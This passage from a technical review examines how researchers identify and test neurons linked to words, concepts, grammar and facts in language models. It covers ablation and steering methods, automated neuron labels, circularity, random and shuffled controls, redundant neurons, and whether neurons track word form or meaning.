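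Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) provide the clearest comparison of methods in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, an audit of 17 models. They ranked neurons by how specific they seemed to Chinese or English, switched off the top-ranked ones, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting each language. When they ranked neurons by gradient times activation, ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. They then ranked neurons in nine of the models by how much more active they were for one language, and the Chinese and English results each held in seven. A researcher who used only one of these rankings could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the models organise languages.

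### How reliable are neuron labels?

Researchers often name a neuron after whatever its most activating texts have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this practice on BERT, an early language model from Google. Their "neurons" were coordinates of the final layer's output rather than MLP neurons. They collected 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For neuron 221, the most activating Quora sentences asked about the meanings of songs. Those from one Wikipedia set began with dates and described historical events, and those from the novels had characters pulling objects out of pockets and bags.

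Annotators then looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a direction's top sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also found a pattern for 82% of random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. A pattern in the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this variation to the narrowness of each source, to similar sentences lying close together in BERT's representation, and to annotators seeing patterns that weren't there.

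However, for 1.9% of the pairs of neurons and common tokens, the token became steadily more or less frequent in all four sources as the neuron's activation rose, which is far above chance. So a dog neuron found using text from a pet forum might be real, but its label needs checking on other kinds of text.

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each neuron, then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation. The researchers scored each explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 explanations with scores of at least 0.8, a level that only about 0.6% of the neurons reached.

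The first test checked whether each neuron was active on all and only the text that its explanation described. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of them, and only 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the explanation. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The original scores could miss such errors because they came from only ten text excerpts per neuron, five of them chosen for high activation. A neuron that responds only to "2000" could get a perfect score for "the years 2000 and 2001" if the excerpts did not include "2001".

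Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the causal role their explanations implied. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If some neurons encode the year, giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers swapped the values of neurons whose explanations mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places in similar tasks. In most tasks, swapping neurons with matching explanations worked no better than swapping random neurons. Only the neurons for numbers did better, but still much worse than neurons the researchers had chosen because they were active on the relevant words.

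That last comparison favours activation contrast. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the relevant words accounted for 80% of the causal effect. This makes sense, since swapping detectors in the first layer should mostly change which word the later layers receive. Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron changed the answer, although such neurons exist elsewhere, such as the Llama neuron that turns "Austin" into "Texas". Newer methods seem to describe activations more accurately than GPT-4 did in 2023, but a description can be accurate about when a neuron is active and still wrong about what it causes.

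### NEAT: from a word list to a set of neurons

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, present a version of ablation search that aims at concepts rather than single predictions. They applied it to GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers. For the concept of hate speech, the method has four steps:

1. Run 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments through the model. Average the last layer's vectors over all tokens in each comment, and then over all comments, to get one concept vector.
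2. Choose a list of target words that represent the concept.
3. Feed the concept vector to the model as if it were a token's initial vector. Switch off one neuron at a time and recalculate the probabilities of the target words.
4. Rank the neurons by the total change in the log-probabilities of those words, and keep the top ones.

If $P(t)$ is the probability of target word $t$ before the ablation and $Q_i(t)$ its probability after switching off neuron $i$, the neuron's score is

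$$E_i = \sum_{t\in T}\left|\log Q_i(t)-\log P(t)\right|.$$

Averaging the comments into one vector saves a lot of computation, because each neuron needs one test instead of 2,000. But the model then processes a vector unlike any token it was trained on. In step 3, Kavuri and colleagues convert the altered layer's output into probabilities without running the later layers, so the score covers only the direct effect.

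The score also has two weaknesses as a measure of what a neuron promotes. Because it uses absolute values, a neuron that suppresses slurs can rank as high as one that promotes them. A word can also contribute to the score merely because other words' logits changed. The dog neuron in the earlier five-word example would score 0.63 for the target "table", whose logit it doesn't affect, and only 0.56 for "puppy".

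To test the hate-speech neurons, Kavuri and colleagues switched off the top ten and measured the probability of the correct last token in ten hateful sentences, which averaged 0.000005. When they instead switched off the ten neurons with the longest output vectors, the probability averaged 0.987. They concluded that the hate-speech neurons are strongly associated with the representation of hate speech.

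General damage to the model would explain the numbers at least as well as an effect specific to hate speech. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a model that guessed at random would give the correct one a probability of about 0.00002, four times the probability GPT-2 gave it after the ablation. The drop was also nearly the same in all ten sentences, which came from the same 2,000 comments that produced the concept vector. The test included no neutral sentences, so it can't show whether the model would have done just as badly on unrelated text such as a recipe.

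The gender experiments are more informative. Kavuri and colleagues built one concept vector from male-stereotyped biographies and one from female-stereotyped ones. They scored each neuron by its effect on words such as "he", "father" and "king" minus its effect on words such as "she", "mother" and "queen", or the reverse. They then checked whether the model assigned more probability to masculine or feminine words after biographies of men and women.

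| Neurons switched off | Correct for men | Correct for women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 male neuron | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 11 male neurons | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 1 female neuron | 97.6% | 13.9% |
| 11 female neurons | 96.5% | 2.9% |

Random damage would probably not produce such opposite results, so these neurons seem to affect gendered words selectively. But the test compares masculine words with feminine words, which is almost exactly what the selection score measured. The higher accuracy for women after removing male neurons isn't independent evidence either, because the model then prefers feminine words for nearly everyone. In their appendix, Kavuri and colleagues conclude from a related test that such neurons link gender to pronouns and don't merely store bias.

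They also used 561 pairs of sentences about stereotypes in India. The unaltered model preferred the stereotypical sentence in 61.3% of pairs, and this fell to 50.3% without 11 male neurons and 50.1% without 11 female ones. They interpret this as removing bias. However, a model that could no longer tell the sentences apart would also score about 50%, and none of their comparison methods used random neurons.

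### The circularity problem

Suppose a researcher ranks neurons by their effect on "dog", "puppy" and "hound", switches off the top ten, and reports that these three words became less likely. This result follows from how the neurons were chosen, so it doesn't show that they represent dogs. Even if no neuron represented dogs, some would affect these three words more than others, and those would rank highest.

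Activation contrast has a statistical version of the same problem. If the scores of 100,000 neurons unrelated to a concept varied only by chance, following a normal distribution, the highest score would still be more than four standard deviations above the average. In a representative model, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons that best separated a concept from others did so by about 6 standard deviations on the examples used to choose them, but by about 2 on new examples. For several concepts, the result on new examples was below the level for "pseudo-concepts", which don't correspond to anything real.

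The remedy is to choose neurons using some words and test them on others. A researcher could select neurons using "dog" and "puppy", then test them on "hound" and "terrier" in sentences not used in the selection. Even then, a fall in the model's score for "hound" is evidence of a shared concept only if it is larger than the similarity between the unembedding vectors of "hound" and "dog" predicts. A researcher can estimate the expected fall by applying the same selection procedure to arbitrary word lists and measuring how much the scores change for held-out words with similar unembedding vectors.

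### Five readings of a family effect

When an intervention affects several related words together, there are at least five possible explanations. The neurons may affect a single token, or a word form and its inflections. They may be specific to one sense as expressed in one language. They may track a topic, and so affect words for anything people mention in the same situations. Or they may represent a concept, in which case their effect depends on the meaning, however a text expresses it.

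In the table, "plant" means a factory. "Yes" means the explanation predicts a larger effect than similar unembedding vectors alone would produce.

| Reading | Inflection: "plants" | Synonym: "factory" | Other sense: a garden plant | Translation: French "usine" | Co-occurring word: "workers" | Description: "the building where they assemble the cars" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
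| Word form | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sense | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Topical association | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Concept | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Interventions commonly make a word, its plural and a synonym all less likely. This result rules out only the possibilities that the intervention affects a single token or just the forms of one word. Testing translations and descriptions helps distinguish an effect on one sense of a word from an effect on a concept. Researchers also need co-occurring words to distinguish a concept from a topic, but they often fail to test these separately. To check whether they could steer a model towards Paris, Wu and colleagues counted "Paris", "France", "Eiffel" and "French" together as target words. A rise in "Eiffel" fits a concept of Paris and a topic such as French tourism equally well.

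Real neurons may not match any one row exactly. Intervening on a concept neuron for factories might make "workers" slightly less likely, because workers are less relevant when the text is no longer about a factory. We should then compare the drop for "workers" with the drop for "factory". The test with another sense needs sentences in which "plant" is about equally likely with both meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) varies word and sense independently in this way.

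Numbers are an unusually good test of whether neurons respond to a concept or a shared word, because "17" and "seventeen" mean the same but share no characters. Wu and colleagues took neurons that are most active around a particular number and correlated each neuron's response to digits with its response to the spelled-out words. The correlations were 0.59 to 0.70 in Llama, Phi and Mistral models, which suggests that these neurons respond partly to the quantity. But random neurons had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51, and without that baseline the evidence for a concept would look about twice as strong as it is.

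### Controls

Random neurons are the most common control, and researchers should at least draw them from the same layers as the targeted neurons. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off 5,228 neurons associated with grammatical categories, 1.1% of the model's total, changed the category of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it in about 3.6%.

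That gap is large, but part of it may come from the random neurons being less active. Most neurons are only weakly active on any given text, so switching off random ones removes very little. A stricter control uses neurons with similar activations on the test sentences and output vectors of similar length, but no known connection to the concept. If switching those off also changed a third of the predictions, there would be much less reason to think the grammar neurons play a special role.

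Unrelated words also serve as comparisons. An ablation that shifted the model's predictions towards generally common words would lower the probabilities of "puppy", "hound" and "terrier" together because they are all fairly rare. Comparison words should therefore match the family in frequency, number of tokens, and probability before the intervention. If the probability of "violin" falls as much as that of "hound" in sentences where both were equally likely, the effect isn't specific to dogs.

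Researchers can also compare related and unrelated prompts. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) did this with Llama 2 7B in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*. They used integrated gradients to find about 13 to 15 neurons for each multiple-choice question. They gave less weight to neurons that recurred across questions, and removed "common neurons" that mostly promoted option letters or words such as "and". Suppressing the remaining neurons changed the probability of the right answer 5.6 times as much for the original question as for questions from unrelated school subjects. For questions in different languages, the ratio was 36. Neurons chosen only for high activation had ratios of about 1. The comparison shows specificity, but giving less weight to recurring neurons builds some of that specificity into the selection. Chen and colleagues also appear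 to have tested each set of neurons on the question used to find it.

Researchers also need to check for general damage, including when they boost neurons, by measuring perplexity or KL divergence on ordinary text unrelated to the family. When Wu and colleagues picked the neurons most selective for a concept and held single neurons at a chosen value, the output got worse but the concept did not appear in it.

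A missing effect can mislead too, because other neurons may carry the same information. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) describes an experiment on 53 to 92 of 9,216 units that distinguish human from machine-written text. Replacing their values with averages lowered a classifier's accuracy by only about 1 percentage point for text from one of six generators, and had no clear effect for the other five. Yet giving these units their values from a machine-written text changed the classifier's label for human texts 10 to 16 times as often as doing the same with random units. Similarly, a few neurons may contribute to "hound" even if ablating them leaves it unchanged. A researcher would also have to swap in their values from a different sentence before ruling them out.

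## Which words change when a small group of neurons is switched off or turned up?

Researchers at Goodfire have catalogued thousands of small groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Most affect a single word, a fixed phrase or a grammatical choice. A minority promote the vocabulary of a topic. The researchers did not measure effects on synonyms. Experiments on larger families, such as facts about company CEOs, changed thousands of neurons at once.

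### From ten million prompts to groups of neurons

NEAT and similar methods start with a concept and look for neurons that affect words for it. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) first looked for neuron communities, groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together across many prompts, and then examined what each group did. Because they didn't start with a concept or a list of target words, they avoided NEAT's circularity.

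Half of their ten million prompts came from educational web pages, and the rest came from English Wikipedia and mathematical web text. They added about half a million prompts from smaller sources such as program code and quiz questions. The method has four steps:

1. For each prompt, find the token that the model rates most likely to come next. Score every neuron at the last position by gradient times activation, ignoring the sign, and keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.
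2. Build a graph that links two neurons if both make the list for the same prompts much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Run the Leiden algorithm, which divides a graph into groups with strong internal links. Repeat this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. Ablate the neurons in each group on about ten million new prompts, and measure how far the predictions change.

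The correction for frequency in step 2 matters because some neurons appear on the lists very often. Two unrelated neurons that each appear for 1% of ten million prompts would appear together about 1,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 32. Shilov and colleagues required a count at least eight standard deviations above the expected one, which here would be about 1,250. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which appeared for more than a fifth of all prompts.

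The survey left out the last two of the model's 32 layers, where the scores were spread over more neurons and the groups were harder to separate. Neurons near the output tend to have the clearest direct effects on words, so the survey may have missed some groups that directly make families of words more or less likely.

The last step consists of three ablations. In each, the researchers set neurons to zero at the final position and calculated the KL divergence from the original prediction:

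- Switching off the group had to change the prediction substantially, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7. This makes the group "necessary".
- Switching off all MLP neurons in the same layers, apart from the always-on ones, also had to produce a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Keeping only the group and the always-on neurons in those layers had to preserve the prediction, with a divergence of at most 0.2. This makes the group "sufficient".

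If the model had been certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 would mean that the token's probability had fallen to about 50%, and a divergence of 0.2 would mean that it had fallen to about 82%. The second test is needed because any group would look sufficient in layers that contribute nothing to the prediction. "Sufficient" here means only that the group can replace the MLP neurons in its own layers, since the attention blocks and all the other layers keep running.

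### Six neurons for the words after "an"

One of the groups promotes words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". It passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". Shilov and colleagues then examined six of its neurons, each in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. They used 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed the tests on them.

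| Change to the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Switch off all MLP neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token originally had an average probability of 0.57, so a change of 0.42 is very large. Six of the 86,016 neurons in these layers, together with four others, accounted for nearly all of the MLP blocks' contribution to these predictions. Switching off six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. Removing only the six did more damage than removing nearly everything in the layers, perhaps because the remaining neurons still promoted particular words that don't fit after "an".

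After "Diagnostic services play an", switching off the six neurons changed the model's top prediction from "essential", with a probability of 0.75, to "crucial", with 0.33. "Crucial" had at most the remaining 0.25 before the ablation, so its probability rose while that of its near-synonym fell.

These neurons apparently affect which words can follow "an" without changing the meaning of the prediction. They promote "essential", "example" and "apple", which share only an initial vowel sound. A concept neuron for importance would change the probabilities of "essential" and "crucial" in the same direction. A researcher who switched these neurons off and tested only "essential", "important" and "integral" would see a family of related words become less likely, and could easily conclude that the neurons represent importance.

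### Single words, fixed phrases and endings

Two neurons in layer 29 suppress the word "fraction". Switching them off raised the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 0.21 to 0.74. If this changed no other logit, the logit of "fractions" must have risen by about 2.4. The probability of every other word, including "portions" and "percentages", would then have fallen to about a third of its earlier value, even if the two neurons have no connection to those words.

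Shilov and colleagues describe these neurons as suppressing the token "fraction", but the top prediction in their example is the plural, "fractions", so the neurons may act on both forms. That would be unsurprising because neurons this close to the output push tokens with similar unembedding vectors in the same direction. For the same reason, they should have some effect on "portion", but Shilov and colleagues don't report the logits needed to check this.

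Another group promotes the phrase "each other". After "farmers often come together to help", the model predicted "each" with a probability of 0.81. When the researchers switched off six neurons, the top prediction became "their", with a probability of 0.67. The group promotes "each" only where it begins this phrase, so its effect is narrower than a word form, and it has no obvious connection to synonyms such as "one another". Testing "one another" in the same sentences would show whether the neurons respond to the idea of mutual help or only to the phrase "each other".

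Other groups detect something about the word the model has just read. Nine neurons in the first seven layers detect the plural ending "-s". After "Finally, some NGOs", the model's top prediction was "are", with a probability of 0.13. With the nine neurons switched off, the top prediction was "leaders", with a probability of 0.53, as if the text had said "some NGO". Another group of eight neurons detects the adverb ending "-ly". When these were switched off, the top prediction after "two independent normally" changed from "distributed" to "variables", which would fit after "normal".

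These two groups affect inflection and derivation by helping the model distinguish forms of the same word in its input. Intervening on them changes the probabilities of the words that could come next, whereas a neuron that makes "dog" and "dogs" more likely together affects the related forms themselves. A researcher who looked for changes in the probability of "NGOs" itself would probably miss the group's function.

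Agreement can also depend on words further back. One prompt describes putting ten cards into five envelopes and ends with "so that there". The model's top prediction was "are", but ablating nine neurons spread over nine layers changed it to "is". The ablation moved these two forms of the same verb in opposite directions. As with "essential" and "crucial", the neurons favor one related word over another rather than promoting all of them.

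### How common are groups that affect a family?

Small groups of neurons passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. A single group passed in at least four layers together on 8.7% of prompts, and in at least 12 on 3.3%. Groups of at most 16 neurons were enough for 6.7% of prompts. Shilov and colleagues call these prompts "explained", meaning that the group accounts for what certain layers contribute, not the whole prediction.

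Some of this coverage would arise even without meaningful groups. In a separate experiment on a million prompts, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups while keeping each neuron in its own layer. The shuffled groups covered 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. This is a stronger control than random neurons, because the shuffled groups contain neurons already known to be influential. The result suggests that more than a quarter of the coverage could come from grouping influential neurons in almost any combination.

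The same experiment supports choosing neurons by their estimated effect. When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons only by activation size, the resulting groups covered 2.72% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. A neuron can be highly active at a position without having much effect on the next word.

The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort 5,281 neuron groups into eight classes based on what each group does. For each group, they gave the model up to 100 prompts, along with the top three predictions before and after each ablation.

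| Class | Share of the prompts these groups explain | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Sub-word completion | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Common phrases, token suppression and sub-word completion together make up about 70% of the groups. Grammar groups are rare but useful on many prompts, as expected for neurons that help with a word as common as "an". Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be wrong or too broad. The method finds frequent behaviours more easily, and it may split a neuron's collaborators into separate groups because each run of the algorithm assigns a neuron to only one group. The proportions therefore describe the groups this method found rather than the model's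 neurons in general.

Topic groups are the closest to what most people would call a family of related words. They promote the vocabulary of a field such as football or abstract algebra, without any one word dominating. There were about 475 of them, but they explained few prompts. According to the classifier's instructions, predictions should still be plausible for the field after a topic group is ablated. If the label is accurate, switching off a football group changes which football word the model predicts, but the model still predicts football words. This makes sense because the ablation affects only the last position, so later attention layers can still read the topic from earlier positions.

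Shilov and colleagues did not measure whether synonyms move together. One detailed label in their "common phrases" class covers neuron groups that select a particular content word or a near-synonym, such as "end" rather than "goal" or "aim", but they don't report how often the classifier used it. Even frequent use would not show that synonyms move together, because a group that chooses between synonyms would raise one and lower the others.

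### Families of facts

A family can also be a set of facts that share a relation, such as who runs a company or which country a landmark is in. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that help with one relation regardless of the person, company or place involved. They studied 12 relations, each with more than 300 facts, in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

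For each relation, they gave the model prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:" and kept those it answered correctly. They averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a prompt and used average precision to measure how well that average distinguished the relation's prompts from those of other relations. They then set the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 new facts about different subjects. They counted an answer as correct if its first two tokens were right.

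Liu and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than most of the studies discussed so far, to mean one output of any of the three weight matrices in an MLP layer. Setting a gate or input value to zero silences an ordinary MLP neuron, because the neuron's activation is the product of the two. Setting an output of the third matrix to zero removes one coordinate of what the whole layer adds to the residual stream. In the 7B model, 3,000 of these units are only about 0.4% of the total, but that is still hundreds of times as many as the two neurons for "fraction" or the six for words after "an".

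Accuracy on new facts fell clearly for most relations, whereas switching off 3,000 random units made little difference on average over ten draws. Accuracy reached zero for only one relation, the countries of landmarks in the 13B model. For the others, the model still got some facts right, so the neurons did not affect every fact in a family equally. Switching off more units made the model lose more of the remaining facts.

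The effects also crossed from one relation to another:

- Switching off the units for people's fathers reduced accuracy on their mothers. The two sets shared 2,053 of their 3,000 units, and the facts were about many of the same people.
- Switching off the units for an athlete's sport reduced accuracy on the position they play, but not the other way round. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify the sport before it can name the position.
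- Switching off the units for the constellation of a star reduced accuracy on the continent of a landmark. Both relations involve location, but only loosely.
- In some cases, switching off one relation's units improved accuracy on another.

Liu and colleagues conclude that these neurons respond to the relation itself, because the facts used to test them had no subjects in common with the facts used to choose them. But both sets of prompts followed the same templates, so neurons that detect the words "The CEO of" would also score highly for that relation, and switching them off would disrupt it. However, they also found that some relation neurons transfer across languages, which is harder to explain by English wording alone.

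The result provides little evidence about related words, because the answers to CEO questions are people's names, which have no more meaning in common than other names do. Accuracy also doesn't show which answer replaced the correct one. If the model outputs the name of another technology executive instead of Jensen Huang, it may still encode that the question is about running a company.

### Turning up many neurons, or adding one direction

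Starting with *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau and colleagues introduced the idea of turning up a concept's neurons, which they called "expert units", to make a model write about that concept. Harada and Hamada used the same approach to study personality traits, and found that a probe's readings shifted much more than the model's answers.

The researchers set neurons for the target trait to the 99th percentile of their activations on statements about that trait. They set neurons for the trait the statement actually described to the first percentile of their activations on statements about other traits. When they did this only in layer 16, the probe's readings shifted, but the model almost never named the target trait. To change the answers, they had to intervene on roughly 138,000 neurons across the entire model.

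The probe's input is the residual stream, and the neurons add their output directly to it. Changing the activations of thousands of neurons that correlate with a trait is therefore likely to change the probe's output, whatever the rest of the model does with the information. But the change can only affect the answer through the remaining layers, where other components may outweigh it, so a probe result can't replace measuring the words themselves.

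Boosting alone changed the probe's reading to the target trait with few errors. Suppression alone removed evidence for the original trait without favouring any particular replacement, so most of the readings that changed went to an unintended trait. Even with boosting and suppression combined, the model's answers were imprecise. When Harada and Hamada tried to induce agreeableness or negative emotionality, the model often answered "Extraversion" instead. This may be because the neurons for extraversion overlapped more than most with those for other traits.

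Only five trait names counted as answers, so the experiment can't show whether "outgoing" or "sociable" became more likely along with "Extraversion". Harada and Hamada also appear to have chosen the neurons using the same 60 statements they later used to test them. They describe no test with equally large sets of random neurons, so it is hard to know how much of the change in the answers reflects the traits and how much comes from forcing almost a third of the model's neurons to extreme values.

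Researchers can also boost neurons without labelled examples or further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the output vectors of individual neurons as steering vectors, which are directions added to the residual stream to change what the model does. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on both what activates them and what they contribute to the output. The evidence for these choices included passages that strongly activate a neuron, automated descriptions and a method for interpreting output vectors.

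These neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Using them to detect harmful text generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than using classifiers trained on labelled examples.

This is a better result for individual neurons than Wu and colleagues obtained when they held the most selective neuron for a concept at a chosen value. The model's text got worse, and the concept didn't appear. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues chose neurons for how selectively they responded, while Shone and Dunlap also considered what the neurons write to the stream.

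Steering with a neuron's output vector means adding a multiple of it to the residual stream, which has the same effect on the stream as raising the neuron's activation by that amount. A neuron normally adds its vector only in certain contexts, but steering removes this restriction. Successful steering is therefore better evidence of what the vector does than of the neuron's usual role. A change in the model's behaviour also doesn't identify which words the vector directly affected. A vector that makes a model write about dogs might raise the probability of "dog" alone, and the model would then stay on the topic because it reads its own output.

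### Why removing one neuron often changes nothing

Shilov and colleagues returned to the six neurons for words after "an" and tested all 64 combinations on 100 prompts. In each test they also switched off all other MLP neurons in the six layers, except the always-on ones. The table labels each neuron with its layer.

| Neurons left on | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
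| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron alone recovers most of the group's effect, but removing it while the other five are on makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting" because several neurons promote the same result and most of them can be absent without changing it. A researcher who ablated the six neurons one at a time would therefore conclude that none of them mattered.

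The softmax function may explain part of this, even if no neuron compensates for another's removal. Suppose that six neurons together give vowel words a lead of 6 in log-odds over all other words, or a probability of 99.8%. If removing one neuron lowers the lead by 1.5, the probability is still 98.9%. If removing several lowers it by 6, the probability falls to 50%. Removing the first neuron can therefore change the logits as much as removing a later one, but barely change the probabilities or the KL divergence. This is another reason to record the logits for every word in a family.

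Some groups have no spare neurons. Seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model copy a name from earlier in the text. In one prompt about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", ablating them changed the prediction from "Delta" to the generic "location". When the researchers tested subsets of this group, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating one neuron can therefore be informative for some groups but not others, and researchers can't know which in advance.

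Facts seem closer to the redundant case. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that researchers usually have to alter many neurons before a model answers a factual question incorrectly. Most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. This fits the gradual loss that Liu and colleagues saw as they switched off more units, and it suggests why trying to remove one fact might affect related ones. A neuron that contributes a concept involved in many facts will tend to matter for all of them.

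A large effect on the output can also mislead. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. These methods retrain a model instead of ablating chosen neurons, but the same caution applies to ablation. If "dog", "puppy" and "hound" all disappear from a model's answers, the model may still contain the information and be able to use it in other contexts.

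The experiments with individual word results measured quite different things, and only some of them compared the chosen neurons with random ones.

| Neurons changed | Words measured | What moved | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six for "an" (Shilov and colleagues) | Whole next-token distribution and top predictions | "Essential" fell and "crucial" rose in the example | Six random neurons; all MLP neurons in the same layers |
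| Two for "fraction" (Shilov and colleagues) | Whole distribution and top predictions | "Fractions" rose from 0.21 to 0.74 in the example | Tests of the same layer with and without the group |
| Six for "each other" (Shilov and colleagues) | Whole distribution and top predictions | "Each" fell and "their" rose in the example | Tests of the same layers with and without the group |
| Nine for plural "-s" (Shilov and colleagues) | Whole distribution and top predictions | "Leaders" replaced "are" as the top prediction after "NGOs" | Tests of the same layers with and without the group |
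| 3,000 units per relation (Liu and colleagues) | First two tokens of the correct answer | Correct answers became rarer for most relations, and for some other relations too | 3,000 random units; facts with other relations |
| Top 30% per personality trait (Harada and Hamada) | Five trait names | Up to about half of answers changed to the target trait | The other trait names, but no random neurons |

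## Do the neurons follow a word's form or its meaning?

When a model processes a word, its neurons' activations depend more on which word it is than on what the word means, though the gap narrows in later layers. The main evidence is *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, an April 2026 preprint in which Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa compared ambiguous words with synonyms in nine models. Their comparison of activations is convincing, but their ablation experiments are much weaker evidence.

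### Four kinds of sentence pair

To separate form from meaning, Ait Hou and Hwa compared pairs of sentences that share a word, a meaning, both or neither. The examples here use "plant" to mean a factory.

| Word | Meaning | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | "plant" (factory) and "plant" (factory) |
| Same | Different | "plant" (factory) and "plant" (in a garden) |
| Different | Same | "plant" (factory) and "factory" |
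| Different | Different | "plant" (factory) and "violin" |

If neurons respond only to the word form, the second pair should activate much the same neurons and the third should overlap no more than the fourth. If they respond only to meaning, the third pair should activate much the same neurons and the second should overlap no more than the fourth.

The sentences came from SemCor, a collection in which human annotators marked the sense of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses and 5 to 15 sentences for each sense. They left out common verbs such as "get" and "take", whose listed senses often differ only in grammar. The comparison with synonyms covers only 251 of the 407 words, because the others had no synonym that appeared often enough in SemCor.

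For each sentence, they recorded the MLP neurons' activations at the word's last token. They measured overlap mainly by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activation patterns are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. The nine models, all from 2023 or earlier, ranged from BERT (110 million parameters) to LLaMA-2-70B (70 billion).

In every model, pairs that shared only the word overlapped more than pairs that shared only the meaning. Pairs that shared both overlapped most, and pairs that shared neither overlapped least. Synonyms therefore activate more of the same neurons than unrelated words do, so meaning seems to have some effect.

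However, part of that effect may be grammatical. A word and its synonym are normally the same part of speech, but Ait Hou and Hwa drew the unrelated words at random from a list that was 38% nouns and 62% verbs, so nearly half of the unrelated pairs would combine a noun with a verb. Some of the extra overlap between "plant" and "factory" could come from both being nouns.

### The lexical contribution ratio

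Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the four overlaps in one number, the lexical contribution ratio:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{O_{\text{word}} - O_{\text{meaning}}}{O_{\text{both}} - O_{\text{neither}}}$$

Here $O_{\text{word}}$ is the average overlap for pairs that share only the word, and $O_{\text{meaning}}$ is the average for pairs that share only the meaning. The other two terms are the averages for pairs that share both and for pairs that share neither. A ratio above zero means that sharing a word adds more overlap than sharing a meaning.

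In LLaMA-2-70B, the average overlap was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning, a difference of 0.041. The ratio was 0.45, so its denominator, the full range, must be about 0.041/0.45 = 0.091.

It would be easy to read 0.45 as "45% of the overlap comes from word form", but that isn't what it means. Suppose that sharing a word adds an amount $F$ to the overlap, that sharing a meaning adds $M$, and that the two simply add up. The numerator is then $F - M$ and the denominator $F + M$, so

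$$\frac{F}{F+M} = \frac{1+R_{\text{lex}}}{2}.$$

For a ratio of 0.45, this gives 0.725, so word form accounts for about 73% of the extra overlap and meaning for about 27%. Sharing a word adds about 0.066 to the overlap, and sharing a meaning adds about 0.025. A ratio of zero would mean word form and meaning contribute equally.

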